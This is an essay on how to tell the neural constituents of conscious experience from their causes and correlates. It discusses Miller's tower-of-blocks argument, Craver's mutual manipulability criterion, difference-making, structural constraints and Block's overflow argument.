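The standard definition of a correlate appears to address this problem by requiring a minimal set with nothing superfluous in it, but Miller asks how anyone would find such a set. The obvious method is to inhibit one correlate after another and see whether the experience persists. Lesions disturb the brain's architecture, so he imagines a technique that can reversibly switch off any chosen group of neurons. He illustrates what this method could achieve with Jenga, a game in which players pull wooden blocks out of a tower until it falls.

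Each block in the tower represents a neural correlate of one particular experience, and the tower falls when that experience disappears or degrades. Researchers have already discarded everything they can exclude by other means, such as activity that correlates only loosely with the experience or whose timing or known function shows that it is not a constituent. The blocks in the bottom third are prerequisites, those in the middle third are constituents and those in the top third are consequences, but the blocks are not labeled. Researchers remove blocks until taking out one more would bring the tower down, which leaves the minimal sufficient set.

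The minimal set that sustains an experience may include prerequisites that are not constituents of it. Suppose researchers remove five such prerequisites and the experience continues, but removing a sixth ends it. The sixth then belongs to the minimal set, perhaps only because the constituents need its input.

The minimal set may also leave out constituents. Suppose the researchers remove five blocks from the middle third without effect, and the tower falls only when they remove a sixth. All six were constituents, but five were redundant, so the minimal set is smaller than the set of constituents. Miller treats this case separately from the previous one because, if both occur together, the minimal set may include some non-constituents while omitting some constituents. The result may also depend on the order of removal, since a block may be critical only after certain others are gone.

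Finally, there may be more than one minimal set. Two groups of constituents might each be enough for the experience when active alone, even though both normally contribute. Researchers who found one group would then be wrong to treat it as the only one.

Chalmers's rule that the correlate is the union of wholly correlated groups would bring back some redundant constituents. But a prerequisite can be just as tightly correlated with the experience, so the rule can't distinguish prerequisites from constituents. According to integrated information theory, which counts silent neurons as well as active ones, none of Miller's three possibilities can arise.

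Miller argues that redundancy within a region is highly probable. A visual experience may involve anything from thousands to millions of neurons specific to it, and it would be surprising if the experience needed every one of them. This argument rests only on the number of neurons, and no experiment has yet identified a redundant constituent. Redundancy between regions is more speculative. During rivalry, for example, the experience of a picture might consist in activity in both the inferior temporal cortex and earlier areas such as V4 and MT, yet survive inhibition of the earlier areas.

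The number of neurons that can change a perceptual judgement may be much smaller than the number whose activity makes up the experience. Stimulating perhaps a few hundred neurons in a monkey's area MT can bias its judgement of which way a pattern is moving, which might seem to show that very few neurons are involved. Miller replies that the monkeys were making difficult decisions, in which slight stimulation could settle a competition between large pools of active neurons.

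Another suggestion is that an experience consists in a process linking several populations, such as synchronised firing or signals travelling back and forth between areas. Miller allows for this but thinks the same uncertainty would return. Claiming that the process is essential does not show that every population taking part in it is a constituent. If researchers inhibited one population, and both the process and the experience continued in the others, the inhibited population might have been a redundant constituent or not a constituent at all.

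### Isolated stimulation

In his earlier papers, Miller held that no combination of recording, inhibition and stimulation had any obvious implications for constitution. The example of a tower of blocks led him to reconsider, because even if removing blocks cannot reveal which ones are constituents, building the tower from nothing might reveal some of them.

Researchers would first map all the neural activity that correlates tightly with one experience. They would then inhibit all of it, along with the looser correlates and the other links in the causal chain, but leave alone whatever keeps the person conscious in general. Next they would stop inhibiting one mapped population at a time and stimulate it. If the person reported the experience while only that mapped population was active, that would be the best evidence available that the population was a constituent of the experience.

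Inhibiting a prerequisite abolishes the experience, even though the prerequisite isn't part of it, because the constituents lose their input. Isolated stimulation avoids this problem. The experimenter provides the input to the constituents directly, so the prerequisite can stay silent. Stimulating the prerequisite alone should produce no experience, since the populations it normally drives are switched off.

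Optogenetics, which neuroscientists use in animals, is roughly the kind of technique required. They give chosen neurons light-sensitive proteins from microbes, then use light to make those neurons fire or fall silent, with a precision close to that of normal neural signalling. Miller thought in 2014 that harmless use in people was still a very long way off. Magnetic and electrical stimulation through the skull are much less precise. They also affect neighbouring tissue, and researchers cannot always tell whether the stimulation is exciting or inhibiting neurons.

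Even with an ideal technique, researchers could not find all the constituents. Once one sufficient group is active and the person has the experience, adding either a redundant constituent or a non-constituent changes nothing. Stimulating other groups separately might reveal another sufficient group, but a redundant population that cannot produce the experience by itself would still look like a non-constituent. Miller reaches the same conclusion in a longer work, *The correlation/constitution distinction problem*, arguing that the combined method might identify some constituents but not all of them.

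A more radical worry is that silencing nearly everything might change what the experience consists of. A population of neurons that is normally only a prerequisite for the experience might become part of it when no other population is active. Miller thinks this is very unlikely because the brain would have to reorganise itself almost instantly, whereas known reorganisations, such as changes in its map of the body after it loses input from a limb, take days or weeks.

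The more serious weakness is that a constituent may work only when it is connected to other active populations. If so, stimulating it alone would not produce the experience, and researchers would wrongly exclude it. They could switch other populations back on until the experience appeared, but they would not know whether the last one they added was a constituent or only kept a constituent working. Miller accepts that isolated stimulation would then be no better than inhibition at separating constituents from prerequisites, so he says only that the method can "arguably" identify some constituents.

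Klein and colleagues give reasons to take this possibility seriously. They compare the picture of the brain behind most searches for correlates to a Lite-Brite, a toy in which children push coloured pegs into a light box. Each peg has its own colour regardless of the pegs around it. Researchers often assume that the neural basis of an experience is similarly independent of its surroundings, but many complex systems do not work this way. Geneticists name fruit fly genes after eye colours, such as white or vermilion, but nobody expects one of these genes to produce a coloured eye by itself. The name describes the effect of changing that gene when all the others are present. If experiences depend on combinations of neural activity in a comparable way, there may be no single population that produces an experience when stimulated alone.

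A positive result from stimulating a neural population in isolation would be more informative than a negative one. It would show that the experience needs no other activity specific to it, provided the general conditions for being conscious hold. After a negative result, the population might not be part of the experience, might be a redundant part, or might be a part that needs other activity that was missing.

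### Does redundancy matter?

Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that researchers need not worry about redundant constituents. If an experience stays exactly the same when some activity stops, that activity cannot help to explain it. The difference between a minimal set of constituents and the full set would then be trivial.

Miller answers that something may make no difference to an experience and still matter to the science of experience. Researchers would want to know whether there is redundancy, why it exists, and whether it depends on how many neurons are active, where they are, or the order in which they stop. He also argues that researchers mainly want to find out which activities belong to the basis of consciousness, and that a redundant constituent belongs to it whether or not it explains anything. This second answer is less persuasive, because Hohwy could reply that it doesn't matter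 whether a constituent belongs to the basis if it explains nothing.

Repeated damage strengthens the case for studying redundancy. If either of two populations of neurons is enough for an experience, a person can lose one without noticing, but the other then becomes indispensable. A researcher who ignored the first population because its loss changed nothing could not explain why later damage to the second had such a large effect. However, this pattern does not prove that the two populations are part of the experience, because two interchangeable prerequisites would produce the same pattern.

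Another objection is that philosophers should wait for better science. Crick and Koch advised researchers to set the hardest problems of consciousness aside until the field had made more progress. Miller agrees that new findings may force him to revise his scenarios, and even that the distinction between correlates and constituents may turn out to be misguided, but he thinks it unwise to postpone the discussion. His tower argument already grants researchers a complete map and perfectly selective inhibition, and they still cannot label the blocks. More precise inhibition would therefore not remove the difficulty, although better stimulation might reduce it.

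### A brain with four units

To check what each intervention reveals, suppose a brain has four units, U, A, B and D, and signals run only forwards. A stimulus activates U, which drives both A and B. Activity in either A or B is enough to drive D, and D produces the report "I see it".

The table compares three hypotheses about where the experience lies. On the first, it consists in the activity of A and B, and either is enough if the other is inactive. On the second, it consists in the activity of U, and on the third, in the activity of D. For each intervention made while the stimulus is present, the table gives the subject's report and whether the subject has the experience on each hypothesis.

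| Intervention | Report | Experience if it lies in A and B | Experience if it lies in U | Experience if it lies in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence U | No | No | No | No |
| Silence A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silence A and B | No | No | Yes | No |
| Silence D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stimulate A with U silent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

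Someone who relied on the two inferences from lesions would conclude that U is part of the experience, because silencing it abolishes the report, and that neither A nor B is, because the report survives the loss of either. If the experience lies in A and B, all of these conclusions are wrong, because U is a prerequisite and A and B are redundant constituents. Removing units one by one would not solve the problem. It would leave U, A and D if the researcher silenced B first, or U, B and D if the researcher silenced A first. Each set includes two units that are not constituents, U and D, and omits one that is.

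The three hypotheses predict the same reports because they agree about the wiring, which alone determines when D becomes active. To choose between them, a researcher needs an assumption that connects reports with experience. Suppose that, as long as nobody interferes with D, the subject reports the experience when and only when it occurs. The hypothesis that the experience lies in U then fails. It implies that when A and B are silent, the subject has the experience but does not report it, and that when the experimenter stimulates A with U silent, the subject reports the experience without having it.

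The other two hypotheses both remain possible. Of the interventions in the table, their predictions differ only for silencing D. If the experience lies in A and B, it continues and the subject loses only the ability to report it. If it lies in D, the experience stops.

Stimulating D while the other three units are silent would not show whether the experience lies in D or in A and B. The subject would say "I see it", but this report would be true only if the experience lies in D. If it lies in A and B, the researcher has merely triggered the unit that produces reports. Assuming that reports remain accurate even when the researcher interferes with D would favour the hypothesis that the experience lies in D, but anyone who thinks that D only reports the experience has no reason to accept that assumption. Stimulating A alone does not settle the question either, because the researcher must leave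 D able to respond to get a report, and so cannot tell whether the experience lies in A or in the activity that A sets off in D.

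## Criteria for telling the parts of a mechanism from its causes

Researchers cannot tell constituents from prerequisites using Miller's tower of blocks, yet biologists seem to draw a similar line routinely. They count the heart's valves as part of the mechanism that pumps blood, and the nerve signals that speed up the heart as causes acting on it. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver tried to capture such judgements in a rule he called mutual manipulability. Roughly, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part.

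A mechanism, in this sense, is a set of things whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate the 2007 conditions for a whole S that does something, ψ, and a thing X that does something, φ. X's φ-ing is part of the mechanism for S's ψ-ing if

- X is part of S;
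- in the relevant conditions, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing;
- in the relevant conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Both changes must come from ideal interventions. An intervention on one thing is ideal with respect to a second if it affects the second only through the first. For example, a drug that suppressed a rat's hippocampus but also weakened its legs would not be an ideal intervention for testing whether the rat needs its hippocampus to navigate.

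The three conditions are together sufficient, but Craver did not claim that every part meets them. He added that X is not a part if neither kind of change is possible. If only one is possible, Craver and colleagues regard the question as open.

Mckilliam illustrates the rule with research on spatial memory. In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky published recordings of activity in the hippocampus of rats moving around familiar surroundings. This was a top-down experiment, because it engaged the animal's ability as a whole and measured what a part was doing. In 1982, Morris and colleagues reported that rats with damage to the hippocampus were worse at navigating. This was a bottom-up experiment, because it changed a part and measured the effect on the ability. The hippocampus is also inside the rat, so all three conditions seem to hold, and neuroscientists concluded that it is part of the mechanism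 of spatial memory.

### The fusiform face area

In consciousness research, the fusiform face area is the standard case in which top-down and bottom-up results agree. Tong and colleagues provided the top-down evidence in 1998, when they scanned people's brains during binocular rivalry and found more activity in the area when people saw a face. Mckilliam treats this as an intervention on the experience. He considers rivalry more precise than showing someone a face, because the pictures stay the same.

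Some of the bottom-up evidence comes from people who developed prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, after damage to the area. Nobody chose where the damage would fall, but Mckilliam still counts it as an intervention because a component has changed and researchers can observe the effect. However, someone who can't recognise faces could still experience them, seeing a face clearly without knowing whose it is.

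Electrical stimulation tests experience more directly. Rangarajan and colleagues (2014) studied epilepsy patients whose doctors were already stimulating their brains for a clinical assessment. They asked each patient to attend to a particular person, face, object or sensation, passed a current through a patch of cortex, and asked what had changed. Mckilliam reports that stimulating certain sites in the fusiform gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains the face area, changed how faces looked but not other aspects of the patients' experience.

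In a new group of patients, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) confirmed that stimulating the right hemisphere, the side not dominant for language, is more effective at producing reports of distorted faces than stimulating the left. Only some face-selective sites had this effect. Sites towards the back of the gyrus seemed more important than those further forward, but the researchers stimulated too few forward sites to be sure.

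A site that responds to faces may therefore satisfy only half of Craver's criterion. If stimulating the site does not change how faces look, the criterion leaves open whether the site is part of the mechanism. If stimulating it does distort how faces look, its activity is probably not just a consequence of seeing a face.

Such a site could still be just a prerequisite for the experience. Suppose the face area only supplied information about faces to another region, and the experience consisted in that region's activity. The face area would still become more active whenever the person saw a face, and a current passed through it would still distort how the face looked by corrupting that information. The agreement between the two kinds of experiment makes the area a serious candidate, but they would also agree if the area were only a prerequisite.

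### Myelin, candles and the motor cortex

Some parts of a mechanism do not meet the criterion. Myelin is a fatty sheath that insulates nerve fibres. Removing it slows the signals travelling along them, but sending a signal has no detectable effect on its ability to insulate. Mckilliam nevertheless thinks it plausible that myelin is part of the fibre's mechanism, since it is neither a cause nor an effect of the signal. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. The bicycle will not go without it, but pedalling does not change it. They argue that every known mechanism relies on stable structures like this.

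Redundant parts can also fail the test. Either kidney alone can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, so removing one may make no measurable difference. Yet both kidneys were regulating it before the operation, like Miller's redundant constituents.

A burning candle shows why the criteria must require X to be part of S. Lighting the candle changes the amount of oxygen in the room, and changing that amount changes the flame. Manipulation works in both directions, yet most people would call this oxygen a background condition of the flame, not a part of it. The part-whole condition excludes it because it lies outside the flame.

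This condition is much harder to apply to experiences. We can see roughly where a flame ends, but we can't say which neural activity lies within an experience without already knowing what the experience consists in. Treating the whole person as S avoids this difficulty but counts too much as part of the mechanism. A frightening sight makes the heart beat faster, stopping the heart soon ends all experience, and the heart is part of the person, so it would meet all three conditions. To exclude it, we would have to add that its effects are too general, since stopping it also ends nearly everything else the body does. Mckilliam accepts that mutual manipulability is a crude test and needs supplementing in this way.

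He thinks the most important limitation for research on consciousness is that the criterion assumes clean interventions and measurements. When a rat runs through a maze, its motor cortex becomes active, and damage to the motor cortex makes it navigate worse. An experimenter who applied the criterion mechanically would conclude that the motor cortex is part of spatial memory. But the experimenter measured memory by watching the rat move, so the motor cortex may be needed only for moving, and the criterion would not reveal the mistake.

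Reports of experience create the same problem. Unit D in the four-unit brain seems to pass the test of mutual manipulability whether the experience lies in D or in A and B, because a stimulus activates D, and silencing or stimulating D changes the report. Researchers have to separate the experience from the means of reporting it before they can use the test to find the experience's parts.

### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

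Some philosophers object that the third condition can never be met. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) illustrates this with *Mimosa*, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The touch makes certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. To show by Craver's rule that the potassium release is part of the movement, a botanist would need an ideal intervention on the movement, one that changed the potassium release only by changing the movement.

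No such intervention is possible, because the movement supervenes on what the plant's parts do, which means it cannot change unless something in the parts changes too. Touching the plant therefore causes both the movement and the changes in the cells, but does not change the cells by way of the movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention that reaches its target by more than one route "fat-handed", and argue that every intervention on a whole is fat-handed. If mutual manipulability were necessary for constitution, nothing would have any constituents. If it is only sufficient, as Craver says, the criterion is consistent but never applies.

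Most philosophers who study mechanisms reject the view that constitution is a kind of causation that runs both ways between the whole and its parts. Causes and effects are supposed to be distinct, and, as Craver and colleagues point out, a nerve impulse does not cause its own rising phase.

Baumgartner and Gebharter propose a different repair, which allows fat-handed interventions but requires researchers to try many ways of changing the whole and check whether each also changes at least one of the proposed parts. If the whole and the parts were separate effects of the same causes, someone should eventually find a way to change the whole alone. The best explanation for repeated failure is that the parts constitute the whole. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, similarly describe the No De-Coupling theory as the view that constitution is whatever best explains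 why nobody can change the whole without changing the parts. The evidence is always provisional, because a later experiment might do so.

This test is useful for ruling out candidates. If some aspect of a person's experience of a face changed while nothing in the face area changed, that aspect could not consist solely in activity there. The test would not settle the dispute between materialists and dualists, since a dualist who believes that laws of nature tie each experience to a neural state also expects the link to hold every time.

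Craver and colleagues answer the objection by redescribing the experiments. They agree that nobody can affect a whole's parts by intervening on the whole, but deny that scientists ever did so. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. They represent this behaviour as a process whose input is the touch and whose output is the backward movement. In a top-down experiment, the researcher produces the input and records what happens later in the process. This is an ordinary causal experiment, in which no whole acts on its own parts.

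On the revised criterion, a neuron's firing is part of the mechanism if

- preventing it while touching the worm stops or alters the backward movement;
- stimulating it produces the backward movement;
- it occurs when a touch leads to the backward movement;
- the firing in all these experiments is of the same kind and within overlapping ranges.

The last condition, matching, rules out combining results that involve different levels of activity in a component. Brushing the worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster, and stimulating that neuron far too strongly can kill it. But brushing the head never kills the neuron, because it does not raise the firing rate nearly as much. The two results therefore do not show that the neuron's ordinary firing is part of a process leading from touch to cell death.

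By this standard, the evidence about the face area is weaker than it first appears. Electrical stimulation is unlikely to reproduce the pattern of activity that a face normally evokes, and the patients described distorted faces. The activity produced by stimulation may therefore differ from the activity recorded in the same tissue during rivalry.

Craver and colleagues conclude that being part of a mechanism means lying causally between its input and its output. They also drop the separate requirement that X be part of S, since whatever lies on the path from input to output already counts as a part. When this criterion is applied to experience, the result depends heavily on which input and output one chooses. Suppose the input is a picture and the output is the words "I see a face". The optic nerve, the face area and the cortex that controls speech all lie between them, so all three are parts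 of the mechanism that turns pictures into reports. It does not follow that the person's experience consists even partly in the activity of the optic nerve. To exclude the optic nerve and the speech areas, we would have to start the process after the nerve and end it before the speech areas, but deciding where the experience starts and ends is the original problem.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, raise the related objection that the revised criterion turns constitution into ordinary causation. The neuron's firing depends on the touch, and the backward movement depends on the firing, but the test does not vary the phenomenon itself, which is the way touches lead to movements. Varying that would mean, for instance, rewiring the worm's brain.

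Baumgartner and Casini also object that the new criterion is only a sufficient condition, so it can't be used to rule out a candidate that fails it. Craver used the original criterion to exclude things as well as include them. He argued, for example, that increased blood flow is not part of the mechanism by which people perform a mental task, because they could still do the task if someone prevented the increase. Researchers who use brain scanners need an argument like this, because the most common scanning method detects changes in blood flow and oxygen, not the firing of neurons.

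### Difference-makers

Klein and colleagues think a science of consciousness can make progress without first separating constituents from causes. They propose looking for difference-makers instead. The pattern of activity in a brain region is a difference-maker for some aspect of experience if some intervention on that pattern, with everything else relevant held fixed, changes that aspect of experience.

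A claim about correlation relates two things, R1 and E1, whereas a claim about difference-making relates four, in the form "R1 rather than R2 makes it the case that the subject has E1 rather than E2." The explanation depends on which alternatives are compared. A virus may explain why someone has a fever rather than none, while something about the person's immune system explains why the fever is severe rather than mild.

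Faces may be an example in the brain. Suppose a population of cells represents each face as a blend of several basic patterns. Changing the blend in one way might make the face look young rather than mature, and changing it in another might make it look friendly rather than suspicious. If we say only that activity R1 goes with the experience of a certain face, we miss how the same cells control different aspects of what the person sees.

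Difference-makers also vary in strength, which Mckilliam illustrates with a radio. Cutting off the mains electricity silences the radio, but it also turns off the fridge and the lights, so the mains has no specific effect on the sound. The radio's own switch is more specific, but it has only two settings, on and off. The volume knob is both specific and systematic. Each position gives a particular volume, and turning the knob clockwise always makes the radio louder, so a listener can predict the effect of an untried position. Klein and colleagues use "specific" a little differently, to mean a roughly one-to-one match between many settings and many effects, as with a tuning dial.

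A radio's knob does nothing unless the radio is switched on, so one difference-maker can determine whether another has any effect. Mckilliam suggests that V1 is more like the switch, and that content-specific regions such as the face area are more like the knob. The standard definition of a correlate cannot capture such distinctions, because under it a neural state either is minimally sufficient for an experience or is not.

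Klein and colleagues also argue that the search for correlates relies on three assumptions about how experience is put together. They call these assumptions the Lite-Brite model, after the toy with coloured pegs.

- Autonomy: whether a neural event is the basis of a given experience does not depend on what else the person is experiencing.
- Uniqueness: activity in a single neural element settles whether a given type of experience occurs.
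- Uniformity: a change of global state, such as falling asleep and dreaming, affects all experiences alike and leaves the link between each experience and its neural basis unchanged.

Any of these could be false. Activity in one region might determine whether someone sees a face rather than a house, while activity in another determines whether they see a face rather than an arm, which would violate Uniqueness. Or someone who has taken marijuana and believes the police are at the door might feel a paranoia that neither the drug nor the belief would produce alone. The belief's effect on experience would then depend on the person's global state, which would violate both Autonomy and Uniformity.

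These cases are imagined, so they do not show that the assumptions fail in real brains. Klein and colleagues say their main point is that researchers who look only for correlates will not notice such interactions if they exist. Finding them takes experiments that vary several things at once and compare more than two experiences.

An obvious objection is that too many things make a difference to experience. A ripe banana in good light makes a difference to whether someone experiences yellow, but it should not count as a neural foundation of consciousness. Klein and colleagues describe two replies. The conservative reply is to admit only difference-makers that constitute the experience, which a banana does not. The liberal reply is to admit them all and prefer the more informative ones. Many changes to a banana do not affect how its colour looks, the same banana looks different in different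 light, and it may make no difference to someone who is distracted. Activity in the visual area V4 is presumably more tightly related to experienced colour. Klein and colleagues favour the liberal reply, partly because researchers have learned a good deal about perception from careful studies of stimuli.

Neither reply shows how to identify constituents. The conservative reply presupposes that we can already tell constituents from causes. The liberal reply ranks variables by how well they control experience, but a mere cause can also control experience very well. If one area passed detailed information about colour to a second, and only the second area's activity constituted the experience, intervening on the first might change experienced colour just as specifically and systematically as intervening on the second.

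Mckilliam would keep the distinction between parts and causes. He treats mutual manipulability as a fallible guide to which variables are parts of the mechanism, and uses specificity and systematicity to find the most important parts. Because he also counts redundant components as parts, he argues that the prefrontal cortex can belong to the mechanism of consciousness without being necessary for experience.

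### Matching the structure of experience

Another proposed criterion is based on the similarities between experiences. Red, for example, looks more like orange than like green. By asking people to match and distinguish many stimuli, psychologists can arrange experiences of one kind in a space where similar ones lie close together. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, argue that the neural basis of such experiences must share this structure. By this criterion, activity in an area that fails to preserve the structure may accompany the experiences but does not underlie them.

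Chalmers requires a neural correlate to match its experience in content. Fink and colleagues extend this requirement from single experiences to the relations within a whole family of them. They hold that a shade of red is identified by its place among all the other colours, so researchers must find the correlate of the whole colour space before they can find the correlate of that shade.

In mathematical terms, they expect a surjective homomorphism from neural states to experiences. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations. If neural state n1 is more similar to n2 than to n3, then the experience for n1 is more similar to the experience for n2 than to the one for n3. The mapping is surjective if every experience in the family has at least one corresponding neural state. Several neural states may correspond to the same experience, so a person's colour experience could stay the same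 after some neurons die.

Fink and colleagues illustrate the constraint with an experiment that Brouwer and Heeger published in 2009. People looked at eight colours of equal lightness while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. The colours formed a ring, evenly spaced by perceived similarity and equally far from grey. The experimenters plotted each area's activity patterns in two dimensions, with similar patterns close together. In V4 the patterns also formed a closed ring in the right order. In V1 they did not, and in a motion-sensitive region that includes MT they were scattered at random. Yet the experimenters could identify the colour a person was looking at more accurately from V1 than from V4. An area can evidently carry plenty of information about colours without arranging them as people experience them.

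On this evidence, Fink and colleagues regard V4 as the best current candidate for the correlate of colour experience, and suggest that V1 processes colour at an earlier stage. V4 matched best again in 2013, when Brouwer and Heeger used a different colour space. But the constraint can only be used to compare areas. V4 does not reproduce the structure perfectly, other areas might fit equally well, and scanners may miss patterns at the level of single neurons. Different ways of measuring similarity also give slightly different colour spaces, and it is unclear which is right. A simple contrast, such as hunger and fullness, may have so little structure that activity almost anywhere in the brain would match it.

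If an experience and its neural basis must share a structure, this constraint can exclude some causes. A prerequisite that arranges colours differently from colour experience cannot be what that experience consists in. But a later prerequisite might already arrange colours as the experience does before passing the information on, and it would match the experience as well as the constituents do.

Requiring neural activity to reflect the structure of the colour space could also exclude a real constituent. Suppose that an experience of red consists of activity in V4 and activity elsewhere that is the same whatever colour the person sees. The second activity would be part of the experience but would not reflect that structure. Fink and colleagues allow that consciousness might need some activity without this structure, but they would class it as an enabling condition or a general correlate of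 consciousness, separate from the correlate of the content.

The consequences of an experience are even harder to exclude. Psychologists infer the structure of colour experience from people's judgements about which colours look alike. Any brain activity that produces those judgements must carry enough of that structure to do so, whether or not it is part of the experience.

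## Whether access and report are part of experience

A brain injury left a patient known as G.K. with visuo-spatial extinction. He could identify a single object on either side, but when shown one on each side, he identified only the one on the right and said he did not see the other. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned his brain during such displays and found that his fusiform face area responded almost as strongly when he denied seeing a face on the left as when he reported seeing one.

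Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, considers three explanations. G.K. may have had an experience of a face without knowing it. The face area may be only part of the core correlate of seeing a face, with the rest inactive. Or it may be the whole core correlate, but something else it needs was missing. G.K. would deny seeing a face in all three cases, so his denial does not help us choose between them.

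Block calls the general problem the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. Researchers looking for the neural basis of experience start with clear cases, in which people confidently report what they see. The processes that make reports possible are active in all these cases, and disabling them ends the reports, so they always look necessary for experience, whether or not they are part of it. The same was true of unit D in the four-unit brain. An independent check would require a case of experience that the subject could not report, and researchers have no agreed way to recognise one.

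Losing the ability to report does not end experience. People with profound global aphasia can neither produce nor understand language, but they clearly see things and feel pain. Block therefore asks how phenomenal consciousness is related to access, meaning the availability of a content for report, reasoning, memory and the control of action. In G.K.'s case, the question is whether there was still something it was like for him to see the face on his left, even though he had no access to it.

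Even if nobody could have an experience without access to it, access might be only one of its causes. Some researchers hold that access is part of experience, and that G.K. therefore could not have experienced the face. Others think that he might have experienced it, but that science could never find out. Block rejects both views.

### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people arrays of letters and numbers, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They said they could see all or almost all of the characters, but could name only about four. Sperling then played a high, middle or low tone just after the array had disappeared, to indicate whether they should report the top, middle or bottom row. They could now name all or almost all of the characters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, they must still have had information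 about most of the array.

Landman and colleagues extended the method in 2003. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then a second array in which a line pointed to one rectangle. People said whether that rectangle had changed orientation. Scores corrected for guessing implied that people could keep track of four rectangles. When the line appeared during the blank interval instead, the estimate rose to between six and seven, even 1.5 seconds after the first array had disappeared. Sligte and colleagues used up to 32 items and found that, with a lot of practice, people could retain the extra information for up to four seconds.

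Block uses these results to argue that experience "overflows" access:

1. People in these experiments experience the specific shapes of all or almost all of the items.
2. Working memory, which makes contents available for report and reasoning, holds only about four items.
3. So people experience more than they have access to.
4. If experience and access differ in capacity, they depend on at least partly different machinery.
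5. Therefore the machinery of experience is at least partly different from the machinery of access.

Several unrelated experiments support the limit of about four. Marc Hauser and colleagues put apple slices one by one into two buckets while a wild monkey watched. Monkeys went to the fuller bucket when the choice was between three slices and four, but chose at random between three and eight.

Block uses "access" in a narrow sense that covers only contents already in working memory. In a broader sense, people have access to every letter, because they could report any of them if the tone came in time. Block rejects the broader sense as a test of experience because attention can also strengthen representations that everyone agrees are unconscious.

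The first premise is the most controversial. The extra information might be stored in the retina, which nobody thinks is part of the experience. Sligte's group tested this with a flash of light, which disrupts what remains in the retina. A flash one second after the array had no effect, but a patterned image at that point reduced people's capacity to the level of working memory. The information was therefore in the cortex by then, but this doesn't show that it was conscious. Block acknowledges that we still have to ask which cortical activity constitutes the experience and which only feeds into it, and that this is the original question.

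### Whether people see every letter or only a sketch

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, who defend global neuronal workspace theory, say that people only think they see all the letters. People can bring any letter into experience by attending to it, so they may believe they were experiencing all of them, just as someone who finds the refrigerator light on whenever they open the door might conclude that it is always on. Dehaene's group cites change blindness, in which people look back and forth between two versions of a picture and miss a large difference between them.

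Block replies that change blindness is open to the same dispute, because people may see the changing object in both pictures but fail to compare the two. He also points out that people say they see the whole array even when nobody has asked them to pick out particular letters, so their belief does not seem to come from noticing how easily they can pick them out.

According to a more moderate reply, people do experience the whole array, but only as a sketch. They see that there are letters everywhere without seeing which letters they are. The details last for a moment as unconscious information, and the tone brings one row of them into experience. This account also predicts that people will say they saw all the letters and will be able to report any row.

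Block answers that Landman's subjects looked straight at the rectangles for half a second, and that the rectangles did not look vague to them. He finds it hard to believe that people could be wrong about this for so long. Yet people can be wrong about how much detail they see. In experiments by McConkie and colleagues, a computer tracked readers' eyes and scrambled all the text except a few letters to the left of where they were looking and about 15 to the right. The readers thought the whole page was normal. Block's explanation is that they did not realise they had built up the page over many glances. That explanation cannot apply to a 50-millisecond display, but a confident impression of detail is still weak evidence that the detail was there.

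He also cites a test that does not depend on cueing. Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues flashed 12 dots and then, after a pause, another 12, which together filled all but one position in a five-by-five grid. People could pick out the missing dot when the two displays seemed to merge into one grid, but not otherwise. Their descriptions of what they saw matched their performance almost perfectly. But people need only the dots' positions to find the gap, so the result does not show that they experience the specific shapes of uncued letters.

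Other researchers are not convinced that experience overflows access. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* describes Morten Overgaard's view that overflow is possible, at least if access means working memory or attention, but that existing data do not demonstrate it. In *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, Schlicht (2012) reinterprets Block's evidence without separating experience from access.

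### The best explanation of all the evidence

Block thinks we should choose the theory that makes the most sense of psychology and neuroscience together. He does not claim that any one experiment solves the puzzle. Astronomers measure the diameter of the moon in several ways and get slightly different answers. They have no error-free measurement to check these against, but they can model the likely errors and keep the models that predict best. Block argues that researchers can likewise question reports without first finding some other direct measure of experience.

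Sensory areas towards the back of the brain send signals through long-range neurons to a workspace further forward, which supports report and reasoning. If the basis of experience lies in the sensory areas and excludes the workspace, the difference in capacity between the two systems explains why people say they see twelve letters but can name only four. If the workspace is part of the basis, their claim to see twelve needs another explanation, such as an illusion.

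This is a reasonable way to argue, but it does not favour Block as clearly as he suggests. His opponents can accept the same two systems and hold that the larger one is unconscious. The two sides still disagree about whether to believe people who say they saw all the letters, and the neural evidence he cites does not settle that.

Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, proposes a more systematic approach that treats phenomenal consciousness as a natural kind, like water. People first identified water as a liquid, but once they knew its underlying nature, they could recognise samples that were not liquid. Researchers might similarly start from reported experiences, discover what these have in common, and look for it where there is no report. But reported experiences also have access in common, so researchers would still have to decide whether to count access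 as part of the kind.

In *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Phillips examines Shea's proposal and experiments on partial report, people's judgements about their own perception, and perception without report. He concludes that none of them has solved the puzzle and recommends humility for now. In *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Consciousness Dilemma*, Balog goes further, arguing that if the concept of experience implies access, experiments have nothing to decide, and if it does not, they cannot decide the matter even in principle.

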